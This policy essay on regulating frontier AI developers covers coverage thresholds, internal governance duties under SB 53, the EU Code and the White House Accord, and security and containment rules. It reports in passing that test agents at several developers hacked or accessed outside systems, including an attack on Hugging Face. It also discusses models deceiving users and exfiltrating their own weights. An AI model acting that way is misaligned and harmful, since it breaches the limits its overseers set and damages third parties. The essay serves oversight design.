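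Compute is also hard to count. Models increasingly learn from synthetic data, which other models generate, and a law has to settle whether generating that data counts as training. Training runs often crash and restart from an earlier point, so some of the work happens twice. If a model keeps learning after release, its total could rise as long as customers use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these questions have answers, but they worry that legislators must choose detailed answers while the methods are changing, and that companies will favour whichever count keeps them below the threshold.

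Existing rules already differ on which computing counts. The EU guidelines include initial training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and synthetic data generation, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. SB 53's definition includes the original training run and later fine-tuning but doesn't mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 6×10^25 FLOP for training and another 5×10^25 to generate the data. Its total is 1.1×10^26 if both count, which is above California's threshold, but only 6×10^25 if California excludes data generation. Official guidance could settle this particular question in a sentence.

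The last part of the argument is that some dangers aren't properties of any model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, an insider might sabotage a safety system, or a company might quietly abolish an internal safeguard. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug maker rarely does anything that makes a drug riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. The failures of 2026 support this comparison. At OpenAI, for example, whether on-call staff stopped a test didn't depend on how much compute was used to train the model.

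This is a good reason to regulate how the whole company behaves, but it doesn't settle which trigger to use. A legislature can choose companies by the models they train and then impose duties on everything those companies do. SB 53, for example, requires a company that trains a large enough model and earns enough money to publish its internal governance practices and explain how it protects unreleased models from theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a combination could be a sensible intermediate step, so their case for a company trigger depends mainly on the weaknesses of compute as a measure.

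They are more sceptical of triggers based on how a model is used. During training, a model may learn to deceive people, and the customer who later uses it has little chance of noticing. Such triggers also burden firms that use AI, and it can be hard to say which uses count. Under Texas's HB 1709, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because it influenced who saw the advertisement.

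A legislature could also cover any model that shows a dangerous ability, rather than rely on proxies. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines frontier models by capability, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. But a developer can avoid such a law by not looking for the ability. Warner's bill reduces this problem by giving the federal government access to covered models for testing, but officials would still need a way to know which models to ask for.

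### Problems with measuring the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a company trigger that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

Companies could try to evade a threshold based on research spending by splitting their budgets between subsidiaries. Toner and Fist raised a similar concern about compute thresholds in an early discussion of frontier regulation, noting that American banks must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large payments into smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with five to ten firms at the frontier.

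They are probably right about subsidiaries, although their sample wording doesn't mention them. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, counts affiliates' revenue and AI spending, regardless of how the company accounts for the spending. It also adds up the previous 36 months, which prevents another problem with the sample wording. Under that wording, a company that spent $2 billion on a model in 2026 and $900 million in each of the next two years would no longer be covered in 2028, even if it was still selling the model.

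Hidden spending is harder to deal with. Outsiders usually can't see a private company's research budget or its compute. If a cloud provider gives a start-up compute in return for shares, the start-up may appear to spend very little. A regulator would need the power to examine contracts as well as accounts.

The more serious objection is that a small firm could build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities become cheap, beyond saying that the largest developers would still need rules of their own. California's legislators made a similar concession in SB 53, in a finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

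The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem. Under Article 51, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the largest models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission can therefore add one dangerous model without lowering the threshold for everyone, but only after someone has identified that model.

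Company size is also a proxy for risk. A company can spend $1 billion on salaries and failed experiments without producing a dangerous model, while a better-run competitor builds a stronger model for half as much. Size is a better indicator of whether a company can afford an audit than of whether its models are dangerous. Its main advantage is that the list of companies spending billions on AI changes more slowly than the technology, so legislators can keep up with the list.

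### Four invented firms

The table applies four tests to invented companies. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a large frontier developer as one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes covering a company whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train if its yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

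The money figures are annual. The table assumes that all the companies' revenue comes from AI, that all their research is on general-purpose models and that they sell in both California and the EU.

| Firm | EU presumption | SB 53 | Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion | Anthropic's combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** 3×10^26 FLOP, $8 billion revenue, $6 billion research | Covered | Covered, with the heavier duties | Covered | Covered |
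| **B:** 2×10^26 FLOP, $90 million revenue, $1.4 billion research | Covered | Covered, with only the lighter duties | Covered | Covered |
| **C:** 6×10^25 FLOP, $2 billion revenue, $1.2 billion research | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| **D:** adapts others' models, $700 million revenue, little research | Not covered unless it retrains a model heavily | Unclear | Not covered | Probably not covered |

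The clearest mistake is SB 53's treatment of Firm B. The company has trained a model at twice California's threshold and spends $1.4 billion a year on research, but it doesn't have to publish a frontier AI framework because its revenue is low. It still has to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it has to publish basic facts about the model, such as the languages it supports, only if it releases the model. The failures of 2026 happened in training and testing, so a well-funded laboratory with an unreleased model is a poor candidate for lighter rules.

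*Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post from the Canary Institute, calls a similar gap in the June federal draft the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence had a valuation of $32 billion and a website of about 320 words. The FRONTIER Act only partly fixes the problem, although the post credits it with a fix. Firm B would have to publish a framework and pay for an annual audit, because it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. But the bill requires both the revenue and the spending, so a laboratory with no revenue would have only the lightest duties even if it spent $5 billion.

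California's original revenue threshold wouldn't have covered Firm B either. Legislators first set the threshold at $100 million to spare start-ups, then raised it to $500 million after opposition, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). A spending test as an alternative to the revenue test would have covered Firm B.

Firm C is a harder case. SB 53 leaves it out completely, although it has the money and staff to comply and may have made up for its smaller training run with better methods. The EU treats it like Firm A, which used five times as much compute. If C's model is well behind the frontier, the EU is asking too much of the firm. Somebody would have to test the model to find out which law is right, because the compute figure alone can't show how capable it is.

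The EU's rules are weaker at covering Firm D. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If Firm D adapts Firm A's model, that threshold is 10^26 FLOP, more than Firm C used to train its whole model. Firm D could remove the model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that compute and not count as a provider.

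Whether SB 53 covers D depends on whether the law counts the compute used to train the model D adapts. Curl thinks it probably does, in which case Airbnb could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. D could reasonably argue otherwise, because the statute defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute, and D used very little. But if D wins that argument, a company could sell products with frontier abilities and have no duties under the law. Curl suggests counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business, which would exclude Airbnb and probably include D.

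Ball and Ramakrishnan's test excludes D because D spends little on research. The test would also miss a laboratory that trained a model as large as B's for $900 million. Anthropic's test would miss that laboratory too if its revenue was as low as B's, whereas SB 53 would at least require it to report incidents. Because Anthropic's test requires a large model as well as money, it would exclude a very rich company that ran thousands of small models together. D earns enough to meet the revenue threshold in Anthropic's test, so its coverage depends on whether adapting a model counts as developing one, which the framework doesn't specify.

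A layered trigger would handle these firms better than any single test. Every developer above a compute threshold would report incidents. Those with high revenue or high research spending would also have the heavier duties. Officials could designate a company like D if its changes made a model dangerous, and the company could challenge the decision in court.

### Updating the trigger

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what "frontier" means. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the cutting edge from models above a certain level of risk. If a law is meant to cover the cutting edge, its threshold should rise as developers train larger models. If it is meant to cover risky models, the threshold may need to fall, because better methods let developers get the same dangerous ability from less compute. A legislature should say which meaning it intends before it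 asks officials to update the threshold.

The EU has not updated the AI Act's threshold, although the European Commission can change it without a new law. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. In April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI*.

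California gives its officials less power. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed this to satisfy opponents. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what it must consider, including whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Developers can estimate compute in advance because they plan their training runs, but outsiders often can't verify it because many developers don't publish the total. Revenue is easier to verify from audited accounts, but a fast-growing company may not be able to predict its revenue for the year.

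The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review its thresholds at least every two years, but they could only raise them. Officials would also have to consider more efficient algorithms, which are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. A ban on lowering the threshold stops an agency from extending its own power to small companies, but advance notice, published evidence and a right to go to court would provide much of the same protection while still allowing a lower threshold. Anthropic proposes a similar approach, with a review at least once a year and procedural and judicial limits on the agency.

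A regulator can tell in several ways that a trigger is out of date. If a law meant for five companies covers fifty, the threshold is probably too low, or the law also needs a financial test. If models just below the threshold do as well as covered models in tests of hacking or biological knowledge, compute no longer measures what the legislature cared about. A cluster of models at 9.9×10^25 FLOP, just under California's threshold, would suggest that developers are limiting compute to avoid the law.

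The worst sign would be a serious incident at a company the law doesn't cover. California might not hear about it, because SB 53 encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models, and a company that has never trained a frontier model has no reporting duties under the law.

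## Requiring internal governance that works

Once a law covers a company, the legislature has to decide what that company must do about its own governance. Six companies have already agreed on an outline. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document in which each company promises four layers of control over its most advanced models. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.)

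### The four layers of the White House Accord

The first layer is internal controls. Companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They also promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways," according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes most of the text. Taken literally, the second promise commits companies to a result, and models from at least three of the signatories had already hacked or accessed systems in unintended ways before the ceremony.

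The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether someone fixes the problems. In the Hugging Face case, such a team might have noticed that an alarm had gone off as designed and that the people who received it had let the test run.

The third layer is an external auditor or evaluator, who makes the same assessment from outside. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone else and must make sure problems are fixed. The committee's purpose is to get bad news to someone who doesn't run the release schedule. Banks and other listed companies have used versions of this arrangement for decades.

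The signatories left most of the details open. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists the gaps: who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, how auditors should test, whether anyone publishes the results, and what the board committee must do about a serious finding. No agency supervises the companies, and they face no penalty for breaking a promise. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that each company can also choose its own auditor and testing method. Two favourable reports may therefore have little in common.

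Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how a company could exploit this. It could hire the firm that helped design its controls to review them, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from strict rules about who may perform them, but the Accord as written would allow both practices.

A less obvious gap is that the internal team and the auditor both test whether safeguards are "operating as intended." The company decides what it intends, so a safeguard can pass even if it covers the wrong activity. Before July, an auditor could have found that OpenAI's monitoring of internal coding work operated as intended and still missed how little the company watched its research agents.

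#### What a board committee needs

The fourth layer also depends heavily on what "independent" means. US rules for listed companies already bar audit committee members from taking consulting fees from the company. That helps, but at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him, even if they formally qualify as independent.

A statute can ensure that warnings reach directors, though it can't give them the courage to act. Under Delaware's Caremark rule, directors are fairly safe from liability if warnings never reach them. A legislature could change this by requiring the security team to report directly to the committee every severe alert that it can't explain within a week. It could also require the head of the internal checking team to meet the committee without executives present, and let the committee hire its own experts. An inspector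 can verify each of these from emails, minutes and invoices, but can't do the same for a requirement that the board "oversee" AI safety.

#### Progress since September

For two months, little was visible beyond OpenAI's November agreement with four outside evaluators. On 3 December, administration officials met the six companies and set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. The companies also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Their weakest commitment is that they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

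The Accord has mostly produced a timetable so far. That still improves on the original page, which had no dates, because reporters and legislators can ask each company on 1 January which auditor it has hired.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the companies' plan to write standards together may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI developers over an alleged agreement to "pace" development. Companies run less of this risk by following a regulator's standard than by agreeing on one among themselves. The signatories seem open to such a standard, since they wrote that "over time" it may make sense to turn the four layers into law.

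### A plan, a plan that staff follow, and a good plan

A law on internal governance can require a developer to have a plan, to follow it, and to have one that is good enough. These duties are easy to confuse, but a developer can meet the first two without meeting the third. For example, a school can follow its fire plan in every drill even if the plan sends children to a locked exit.

California's SB 53 imposes the first two. A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and what governance practices ensure that staff carry out these measures. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within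 30 days.

But the statute only requires the developer to describe its approach to each topic, and sets no minimum standard for any. A company could write that its chief executive approves every internal deployment after whatever consultation he thinks useful. That would be a bad procedure, but it would arguably satisfy the governance clause, and the company could follow it fully. SB 53 also wouldn't stop a developer from dropping a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February, if it published the change and a justification.

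Illinois's law closely follows California's. From January 2028, a developer's framework must also cover procedures for reviewing and approving deployments, according to National Law Review's summary, and the annual auditor must assess the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance. An auditor who examines a control closely may well conclude that it's useless, but the developer can still reply that the law only required it to do what it had promised.

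Both states punish developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives developers a reason to write vague ones, because precise promises are easier to break. "The night-shift lead can stop any test within ten minutes" creates legal exposure that "We maintain appropriate escalation procedures" doesn't, so a competent company lawyer will prefer the second sentence. A legislature can only prevent this by specifying some of the frameworks' content itself.

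#### The European version

The EU goes further in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk among four groups. A board committee oversees risk management. The executives who run research and products own the risks that their work creates. Another senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and can't also be in charge of research or products. An internal audit function, or something equivalent, gives the board assurance that the whole process is adequate. Signatories also promise to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team needs computing power to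 run its own tests.

The Code is structured like the Accord but comes much closer to requiring a good plan. At least once a year, signatories must assess both whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they write themselves but must justify. The AI Act also requires a developer whose model poses systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, whatever the developer has promised. The European Commission can therefore tell a developer that its mitigation isn't enough, even if the developer did everything in its framework.

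| | Have a plan | Follow it | Have a good enough one |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Four promised layers, no required document | Promised, with no penalty | "Robust" controls, but the company is the judge |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in public | Yes | No |
| Illinois Act, from 2028 | Yes, in public | Yes, with an annual audit | No, although auditors assess internal controls |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes | Yes, for signatories | Partly: developers must mitigate systemic risk and signatories must justify what they accept |

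### What other industries found

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave this style of rule its usual name, management-based regulation, in a 2003 article. Suppose a state wants restaurants to serve safe chicken. It can prescribe a method by telling them to cook chicken to 74°C. It can prescribe a result by forbidding them to sell chicken that contains salmonella. Or it can require each restaurant to work out where its food could become dangerous, write down how it will prevent that, and keep records. Only the third option is management-based regulation, because the state requires the restaurant to plan but lets it decide what the plan contains.

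Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach made most sense where firms differ too much for any single method to suit them all and where regulators can't easily measure results. For catastrophic risk, frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, since regulators can't measure results by counting disasters that haven't happened. It is less clear that developers differ enough to meet the first, because there are only a handful of them, they hire from each other, and their training methods are fairly similar. A few uniform rules might therefore suit them better than the theory suggests.

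#### Pollution plans and safety binders

The best-known test of the idea comes from pollution regulation. During the 1990s, fourteen American states adopted laws that made factories plan how to reduce their toxic chemicals, though many of these laws didn't require factories to carry out their plans. Lori Bennear (2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Because states had acted at different times, she could compare plants that had to plan with plants that didn't. The laws cut reported releases by about 30 percent relative to the comparison plants. The effect faded after roughly six years, probably because factories had by then made the easy improvements.

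That is an impressive result for a law that mostly required paperwork, but it may not carry over to AI. Many of the plans paid for themselves, because a factory that wastes less solvent also buys less. An AI developer that studies its own risks, however, may discover that it should stop a profitable project. The plants also reported their own releases, so some of the drop could reflect changes in reporting.

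A study of workplace safety in California is more sobering, and probably closer to the AI case. Since 1991 the state has required nearly every employer to have a written programme for preventing injuries. John Mendeloff and colleagues at the RAND Corporation (2012) found that after inspectors cited firms for failing to train workers, fix hazards or investigate accidents, injury rates at those firms fell by more than 20 percent over the next two years. But inspectors cited those failures in only about 5 percent of inspections. In roughly another 20 percent, they cited the firm only for lacking a proper written document, and the study found no such benefit. Inspectors don't choose firms at random, so the size of the drop is a rough estimate, but that is unlikely to account for the difference between the two groups.

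Food law offers a way to combine planning with a minimum result. Federal rules let American juice makers design their own safety plans, but their treatment must reduce the most resistant harmful germ likely to occur in the juice at least 100,000-fold. A producer can use heat, ultraviolet light or a new method, but it must show that the method achieves this reduction, however well written its plan is.

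These cases suggest that management-based rules work when firms gain something by looking for problems, or when inspectors examine what staff do as well as what the documents say. Frontier developers gain less from looking for problems than factories did, so an AI law has to depend more on inspection. Where a legislature can measure a result, it should require that result. Although it can't regulate AI catastrophes this way, it can require developers to keep their test agents out of other people's computers.

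### Whether a law can demand adequacy

None of the three American frontier laws requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the same is true of every law in force and every current proposal. That goes too far, because the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risk does require adequacy, although the duty is vague and regulators have barely used it.

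American legislators have also drafted adequacy standards, but enacting them has been much harder. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that forbade developers to deploy a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was removed in negotiations with the governor.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for every developer's framework, drawing on what developers already do, the government's technical analysis and independent research. Examiners would then check separately whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the standards. Private firms might eventually help with the first check, but the government would always do the second itself. Later standards could change the technical requirements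 but could not reduce the public's margin of safety.

The usual objection is that regulators don't yet know what counts as adequate. Nobody can say how many weeks of testing are enough for a new model, or how small the chance of losing control of it should be. The American Enterprise Institute's concern that detailed rules can't keep up applies here, and National Law Review's article on the Accord argues that a requirement to have effective controls and test them independently may stay useful longer than instructions for building a model. Developers might also treat an official minimum as a target and stop there. ARI's ratchet would make it hard to loosen a standard that turned out to be a mistake.

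The reply is convincing about technical safeguards but much less so about organisation. Regulators may not know how to measure a model's tendency to deceive, but they know that somebody on every shift should be able to stop a dangerous test, and that the person who wants a deployment shouldn't be the only one to approve it. The best-documented mistakes of 2026 were largely organisational. A rule about who must approve a deployment also governs conduct, so it should face less First Amendment risk than a rule requiring developers to write about catastrophic risks.

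For the technical questions, a legislature can put the burden of proof on the developer. Britain did this with offshore oil after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion killed 167 people. Operators must now submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that their installation is safe enough, and the regulator must accept it before they can operate. The regulator needs engineers who can spot a bad argument, though they don't need to know the best design for every platform. AI regulators have few people with that skill.

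Delaying a standard until the science improves doesn't stop officials from judging adequacy in the meantime. According to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, on unspecified criteria. If that account is right, developers already face a government standard and would be better off if it were published.

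### Two clauses on internal deployment

The difference between a duty that works and one that doesn't often comes down to drafting. Suppose a legislature wants to control who may approve a risky internal deployment, including a test with the usual safeguards off. A weak clause might read:

> A large frontier developer shall maintain appropriate procedures for senior review of internal deployments that could pose significant risk.

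An inspector who asks for the procedures will get a document but will have almost nothing else to check. The company may count a team leader with three staff as senior, and a mention in a weekly meeting as review. If the inspector finds a dangerous run that nobody reviewed, the company can answer that it hadn't considered the risk significant.

A stronger clause takes more words:

> 1. A developer must not give a high-risk model access to tools, credentials or a network until the developer's deployment officer approves the use in writing. A model is high-risk if it scores higher on the developer's own capability tests than every model the developer has released, or if it runs with its usual safeguards off.
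> 2. The deployment officer must not manage research or products, or receive pay that depends on a release date. A named deputy must be on duty whenever a high-risk model is running.
> 3. The approval must list the systems the model may reach, the test results the officer relied on, any staff objections and the events that require a stop. It may cover repeated runs under the same conditions and expires after 90 days.
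> 4. The officer, the deputy and the head of security may each stop a run immediately. Only the officer may restart it, and must give reasons in writing.
> 5. The chief executive may overrule the officer only after sending both sides' reasons to the board's safety committee.
> 6. The developer must keep the approvals and the access logs for five years.

The inspector can make several checks here, most of which give a yes or no answer. She picks 30 runs from the computing cluster's logs, because a list of approvals would omit any run that nobody approved. An approval timestamped after the run started is a violation. She compares the systems listed on each approval with the credentials the model held and the traffic it sent. She calls the deputy at three in the morning, asks for a harmless run to be stopped, and times how long that takes. She also reads the officer's employment contract.

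OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, a day before agents got back onto the internet. If the stronger clause had applied then, the officer would have had to write down why it was safe to restart and which systems the agents could reach. That might have prompted someone to check the connection. The officer might also have been confident and wrong, but investigators would at least have known who signed the document.

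The clause has drawbacks. Researchers will complain about delays, and they will be partly right, so the clause lets one approval cover many similar runs. A developer could also underuse its capability tests to keep a model off the high-risk list, and the officer may simply approve everything. ARI's tests of meaningful human oversight, written for automated AI research, are useful here. They include whether the volume and speed of the work leave a supervisor time for a real assessment, and whether the supervisor has enough information to verify safety. An officer who signs 60 approvals in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, and an inspector could recognize that problem without technical training.

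### How paper compliance shows itself

Paper compliance means having all the documents that a rule requires while working much as before. The classic example is BP's plan for an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which American regulators had approved before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. It listed walruses among the local wildlife, although none live there, and named a scientist who had died in 2005 as an expert. Other oil companies' plans for the Gulf also mentioned walruses. Someone had evidently copied text from a plan for the Arctic, and neither the companies nor the regulator had read the plans closely.

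A frontier developer would make subtler mistakes, but inspectors can look for similar ones. Risk assessments for quite different models may share whole paragraphs. Approvals may cluster in the week before an audit. A developer may loosen its framework just before it releases a model that would have breached the old version, so inspectors should compare the dates of framework changes and model releases. Minutes that record only that the board committee "noted" each report suggest that the committee never asked for anything. If the deployment officer has approved 200 requests and refused none, an inspector should read a few to check whether they all deserved approval.

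Inspectors often learn more from interviews than from files. Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair (2009) studied Australian mining companies and found that mines with the same corporate safety system could differ greatly in practice. Where workers distrusted managers, people filled in the forms and carried on as before. At an AI developer, an inspector could separately ask several people on the night shift who can stop a test and when somebody last did. If they give different names, the framework doesn't describe how the company works.

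Tidy records shouldn't reassure an inspector too much. Staff who really use a control will sometimes disagree about it, miss a deadline or stop a test that turns out to be harmless, and their records will show this. If a regulator punishes every such entry, developers will soon submit cleaner records, and the regulator will learn less from them.

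## Requiring security and containment

A careful approval procedure does little good if the test machine has an internet connection that nobody knew about. Legislatures therefore also need security rules for frontier developers. These rules are meant to prevent theft of a developer's models and research, and to keep models in training or testing from getting into other people's computers, which is called containment.

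### Theft and escape

A developer's most valuable asset is usually a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. The developer stores them as files, so anyone who copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. The thief might be a foreign intelligence service or an employee with a valid password.

Algorithmic secrets, the methods that make a developer's models better than its competitors', are harder to secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that these secrets are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can reveal one in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means telling each employee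 only what their job requires.

Security measures keep outsiders from stealing a model's weights, while containment keeps the model from acting outside the systems it is allowed to use. Some controls do both. Blocking outgoing traffic, for example, can stop a spy from sending weights abroad and stop an agent from reaching a stranger's server. A developer has its own reason to prevent theft, because it would lose a very expensive product. But when its test agent breaks into another company, that company suffers much of the damage. The case for a legal duty is therefore stronger for containment than for preventing theft.

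Lawmakers gave containment little attention until 2026 because escapes from testing seemed hypothetical. The Carnegie group that includes Ziosi lists unauthorised access to outside databases among the risks first documented in the year after SB 53 passed. After breaches began coming to light in July, experts advising California's governor recommended that the state set baseline standards and require companies to have verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models. The governor released the recommendations on 18 November, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

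### A duty to describe security

The laws of California, New York and Illinois share a core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish and follow a description of their cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. California's SB 53 includes the same requirement, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A promise to use "industry-standard access controls" would probably satisfy it.

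The clause doesn't mention algorithmic secrets or define "unreleased". A developer could argue that a model is no longer unreleased once customers can use it over the internet, even if its weights have never left the developer's servers. A drafter can avoid this argument by requiring the developer to protect the weights until it publishes them.

Containment falls only under a separate item, on catastrophic risk from using models internally. In Illinois, this includes the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if the potential casualties or damage exceed a high threshold. A developer that thinks its test agents couldn't do that much harm could leave the isolation of its test machines out of its framework.

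The Illinois definition of a critical safety incident has a similar gap. It includes the theft of model weights only if someone is killed or injured as a result. A foreign government could therefore copy a frontier model, and the developer might not have to tell Illinois.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes federal minimum standards, which could also cover security. Security standards drawn from the industry's own commitments seem a modest request, since a developer can hardly call a measure impractical if it has already promised to take it.

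### A duty to reach a goal

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to give those models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. The voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do that.

Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its measures should stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, along with any others the company expects. The company then has to take measures that meet the goal, and an appendix lists what it should normally do:

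- keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unapproved device
- encrypt the weights, and recheck at least every six months which people and software may reach them
- run background checks on staff and contractors who could get access
- have security teams attack its defences regularly, and bring in outside reviewers where its own experts aren't enough

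A developer may use a different method that achieves the same objective, but must justify the choice to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The duties last until the developer publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one anybody can already download.

This requires far more of a company than a description does, and an inspector can check the register against the machines. Its weakness is that the company decides which attackers to plan for. A developer could claim that it doesn't expect a foreign intelligence service to target its model, although that would be hard to defend if the model were one of the best in the world.

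The Code also addresses theft better than containment. It treats models as possible insider threats and calls for sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running a model. But the stated objective is to stop the model from copying its own weights out. A sandbox that kept the weights in but let an agent attack Hugging Face would meet that objective. The developer would then have to deal with the attack under the Code's general duty to reduce systemic risk, and a break-in at one company might not be serious enough to count as a systemic risk.

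### A named security level

A legislature could also require a particular level of security. A 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defines five levels for protecting model weights, based on the attacker each should stop. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a company at Security Level 1 (SL1) can keep out amateurs. At SL3 it can withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, and at SL5 it can withstand a state that has made it a priority target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since written five matching levels for algorithmic secrets. The lowest two are mostly ordinary good practice, while the third adds formal classification of secrets, insider-risk controls and separated networks.

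A statute could require SL3 for any model above a certain capability and a higher level for more dangerous ones. A company would have to show the regulator its defences and let skilled testers try to get past them. The three state laws and the EU Code do not require any RAND level, though the Code mentions the RAND report as guidance that developers can compare themselves with.

Some American proposals are moving in this direction. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards, as the US government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. The agencies would publish the levels within six months, which looks optimistic given Europe's trouble with its technical standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a draft in Congress called the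 SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards, while the FRONTIER Act has no binding standards.

Security levels let a regulator require stronger protection as the danger grows, and they prevent a company from choosing to defend only against weak attackers. The highest levels are harder to verify, because a regulator can't have a hostile intelligence service test the company's defenses. A finding that a company had reached SL5 would be an expert opinion, and other experts would probably dispute it.

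### What happened with power grids and payment cards

Prescriptive security rules specify the method, such as encryption, while outcome-based rules specify only the result. American power companies and shops that take payment cards have had to follow security standards for about two decades, and their experience suggests using a mixture of both kinds of rule.

In 2008, federal regulators approved the first cybersecurity standards for the American power grid. The standards let each company decide which of its assets were critical, and most of the duties applied only to those. In April 2009, the security chief of NERC, the industry body that writes the standards, complained that only 29 percent of the companies that own or run power plants had identified even one critical asset. Some of the others were small and may have been right. But companies had a reason not to look hard, and the regulators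 later approved fixed criteria. For example, a power plant of 1,500 megawatts or more can't count as low-impact. A frontier developer that could decide which of its tests are dangerous would also have a reason not to look hard.

No cyberattack is publicly known to have caused a major American blackout either before 2008 or in the decade after, so it is unclear whether the standards prevented any attacks.

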